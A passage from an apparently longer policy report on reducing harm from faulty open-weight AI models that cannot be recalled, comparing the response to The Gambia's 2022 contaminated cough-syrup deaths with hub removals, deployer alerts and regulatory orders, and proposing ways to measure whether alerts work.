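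| 4 October | It suspended imports from the manufacturer | 105 |
| 5 October | WHO sent out an international alert | 106 |

The doctor who raised the alarm worked at The Gambia's only teaching hospital. The country did not routinely count cases of kidney failure, so the ministry had no baseline, but a specialist who saw most of the cases could tell there were too many. The alarm came 35 days after the syrups arrived, and the first public warning came 43 days after that. By 5 October the country had recorded 82 cases and 66 deaths, according to Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues (2025), in *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children*.

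The ministry warned the public before it had proof, relying on what hospital doctors had heard from families about the medicines the children had taken. The main study of the cause did not begin until December. Bittaye and colleagues found that 37 of 63 children with kidney injury had taken a suspect syrup, compared with 16 of 258 children from the same communities.

Acting on early evidence also had a drawback, because the first warning did not cover promethazine syrup. Of the four contaminated products, this turned out to be the one that the most sick children had taken (31 of the 63), and the ministry warned against it nine days later. Many parents could not remember the names of the medicines they had given. Investigators of a chatbot would have a similar problem if families remembered getting advice by phone but not which service had sent it.

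The ministry and its partners, including UNICEF and the Red Cross, then went from house to house collecting the manufacturer's products, along with all paracetamol, promethazine and cough syrups. They publicised the recall on radio and television and in places of worship, and officials spot-checked pharmacies. The response was thorough for a poor country, but nearly all the recorded cases had occurred by then.

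The effect of the international alert is less clear. WHO's *Medical Product Alert N°6/2022* (2022) named the four products and noted that the manufacturer had given WHO no guarantees about their safety. WHO (2023) says it rapidly sent its alerts to the health authorities of all 194 member states, asking them to remove the contaminated medicines, watch their supply chains and report anything they found. Five days after the Gambian alert, SAHPRA (2022), South Africa's medicines regulator, warned the public about the four products, although it had not registered any of them for use there.

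WHO issued further alerts about contaminated syrups in Indonesia in November and Uzbekistan in January. The three countries together had more than 300 deaths. An alert naming four products can prompt other governments to test the syrups sold in their countries, but it cannot remove a different contaminated syrup from a shop. Nobody can tell how many children the alerts protected without a count of the bottles each country found and removed.

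Knowing that diethylene glycol was dangerous had not been enough either. It was also the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937, and *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children* counts at least 15 major outbreaks since then. The Gambia opened a national laboratory for testing food and medicines in June 2026, almost four years after the syrups arrived, according to allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026). The Point's *Court sets date for final brief adoption in AKI case* (2026) reports that the families' court case was still awaiting judgment that July.

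An open-weight model is harder to remove than a syrup because nobody can go from house to house collecting every copy, but it is easier to replace. A clinic can often switch to another model in a day and keep the service running, or set its software to answer every dosing question with the official dosing table.

### What can be done, and by whom

Authorities have at least seven ways to reduce harm from an open-weight model without recalling it.

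| Step | Who can take it | Whom it protects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a corrected version | The developer, or whoever adapted the model | Users of services that install it | Old copies and derivatives |
| Notify deployers | Developer, model hub, ministry or regional centre | Users of services on a register | Services nobody has listed |
| Remove the model from a hub | The hub | People who would have found it there | Copies that people already hold |
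| Stop running or distributing it | Cloud companies and app stores | Users of online services and apps | Private computers |
| Change procurement rules | Governments and donors | Users of services they fund | Everyone else |
| Warn the public | Ministry, radio stations and newspapers | People who recognise the service | People who don't know what they are using |
| Order a deployer to stop | Health, financial or other regulator | Customers of organisations it oversees | Anonymous and foreign operators |

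Only the corrected version repairs the fault itself, but everyone who adapted the model has to redo their work to use it. If Meta corrected Llama 2, Jacaranda would have to tune UlizaLlama again, and then the makers of SALAMA LLM would have to repeat their work. Each new version would also need testing, since tuning can introduce faults, as HelpMum's did. PROMPTS kept running while its deployer changed models, although there is no sign that the change was made because of a fault.

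A notice to deployers is cheaper and can go out the same day. No one seems to have published a count of how many deployers acted on such a notice about an open-weight model. WHO's alerts about the syrups are probably the nearest equivalent, but they went to health authorities that already had a duty to respond. A notice about a model would depend heavily on the register of services described earlier, because a ministry can't write to a clinic it doesn't know is using the model.

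### What happens when a hub removes a model

Removal from hubs has the best evidence of the seven, though most of it concerns image models made for harmful purposes. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hubs for image models whose descriptions advertise uses that hubs prohibit or restrict, mainly sexual images and copies of protected characters. They found 23,947, counting each version and each copy separately. About 12 per cent were still available after the hub that first hosted them had banned them.

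In April 2025, Civitai, a large hub for image models, tightened its rules. The next day, many models from Civitai appeared on an archive site that has no published content policy. They made up 79 per cent of the harmful models added to the archive that month. The number of new harmful models on Civitai hardly changed, with 451 in April and 446 in May.

Hubs had copied about 41 per cent of the models in the study from one another. The archive site, which copies models routinely, held 85 per cent of those copies, so the figure mostly reflects one site's activity. The study also does not show how many banned models disappeared for good, which we would need to know to judge whether removal works.

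Evidence on deepfakes gives a rough idea of what removal can achieve when a model cannot be recalled. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed Civitai and found 33,804 add-on files designed to imitate real people. Civitai later banned deepfakes of real people, and journalists reported that about 5,000 of the banned files had moved to Hugging Face. If the two counts are comparable, only about one in seven reappeared there. The others may have moved elsewhere, and the ban did not affect copies that people had already downloaded, but it probably made many of the files harder for casual users to find.

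10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes how copies of language models without safeguards also remain available after the original or the account that published it is gone. The study covered only public pages, and nobody checked its automatic classifications by hand.

Hubs could do more. Wang and colleagues found that the archive site relied on Hugging Face to store 3,820 of its files, which came from only 424 accounts, so one company could have removed many of them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) proposes that hubs enforce their own terms more actively and require evidence of consent before hosting a model that depicts a real person. Checking models before publication avoids having to chase copies, but it works only if the hub recognises the model's purpose.

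A faulty vaccination model has no group of users eager to preserve it, so removing it would probably work better than removing a deepfake model. The hub should leave a notice on the page explaining the fault. Otherwise a clinic that returns for an update will find nothing and may keep using the old copy. The hub should also keep the files privately, because investigators may need to rerun the model.

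### Hosts, buyers and regulators

A hub only distributes a model's files, but a company that runs the model for its customers can stop running it at once. Wang and colleagues found two companies offering 3,930 of the harmful image models as online services. If both companies dropped these models, users without a suitable computer would lose an easy way to use them, but anyone with the files could still run them.

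App stores can act in the same way. In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its chatbot app, and downloads resumed in April after the company revised its privacy policy. But people who already had the app could keep using it, and the weights of DeepSeek's models remained available throughout. Smaller countries may find it harder to get the same response, because a developer loses less by leaving their markets.

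A poor country has more influence over local services when public money pays for them. A ministry or donor could require every AI service it pays for to respond to a safety alert within two days, by changing the model, blocking the affected type of question or explaining in writing why neither is necessary. Judging by the essential medicines lists, such a rule might fail if a ministry approves a list of models and then forgets about it, because the list may lead clinics to use a model that other countries have stopped using.

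Public warnings should name the service and the type of advice, because hardly any users know which model they are using. "Do not follow child medicine doses from the number 00123" is far more useful on the radio than a warning about a version of Llama. A specific warning is also less likely to frighten people away from services that work well.

A regulator's order is the strongest of these steps against a known deployer. It should be narrow and easy to reverse, because early signals can be wrong, as the one about dolutegravir was. For example, a health ministry could stop a chatbot from answering dosing questions for two weeks while clinicians check it. If the alarm turned out to be false, this would do much less harm than closing the whole service.

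### Which harms these steps can reduce

The benefit depends on how many deployers hear about the fault, how many of them act, and how much of the harm is still to come. If a model causes harm at a steady rate until its deployers replace it, then

share of harm prevented = share reached × share that act × (1 − delay / time in use)

Suppose services normally keep a model for 78 weeks, investigators confirm a fault after 10 weeks, and everyone who responds does so a week later. The last term is then 1 − 11/78, or 0.86. The other figures in this table are invented.

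| Who runs the model | Share reached | Share that act | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics on a ministry's register | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Small private apps | 40% | 50% | 17% |
| Fraudsters | 50% | 2% | 1% |

Alerts therefore look worthwhile for faulty advice and careless deployment, where the people running the model do not want to hurt anyone. If the clinics took three months to respond instead of a week, alerts would still prevent 57 per cent of the harm, down from 70 per cent. If the clinics took six years, alerts would prevent none of it, because the model would have been replaced long before.

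When a model cannot be recalled, detecting deliberate misuse usually does little to stop it. Removing the model from hubs and online services can still put off people with little skill or patience, but it won't stop a determined group that already has the files.

Small private apps fall in between. Their makers usually mean no harm but may not be on any register, and some will ignore an e-mail from a ministry. Requiring each app to list a working contact address and its base model would help the ministry reach more of them. It would not help a farmer who runs an old copy of a crop model on a phone with no connection.

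### Evidence that would settle the matter

The central question is what share of deployers change anything after an alert, and a ministry could measure this cheaply. When the regional centre confirms a fault, its staff could send the same prompt to every affected service on the register before the alert and again 7, 30 and 90 days after it, and they should repeat the prompt several times on each occasion.

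The centre could also test how best to deliver the alert. If 60 services used the faulty model, the centre could e-mail all of them and also phone a randomly chosen half. If 50 per cent of the services that were only e-mailed and 80 per cent of those also phoned would correct the fault within 30 days, the trial would have about a two-in-three chance of showing a clear difference. Combining results from several alerts would make the answer more reliable.

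If four-fifths of registered services give safe answers within a month, the sceptics are wrong about that group, and finding faults is probably worth the money. If most still give the wrong dose after 90 days, finding more faults would achieve little, so the ministry should spend any additional money on enforcing alerts or on defences such as dosing pictures on medicine packets.

Hubs could help researchers find out whether removing a model reduces access to it. Researchers would need download counts for the model and all its known copies for several months before and after its removal, and the same counts for similar models that stayed up. A large and lasting fall in total downloads would show that removal reduces access even though copies survive. It would not show that misuse fell, since a few determined users may do most of the damage. To measure misuse, researchers would have to compare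 fraud complaints or police reports before and after the removal, and they could seldom be sure which model the criminals had used.
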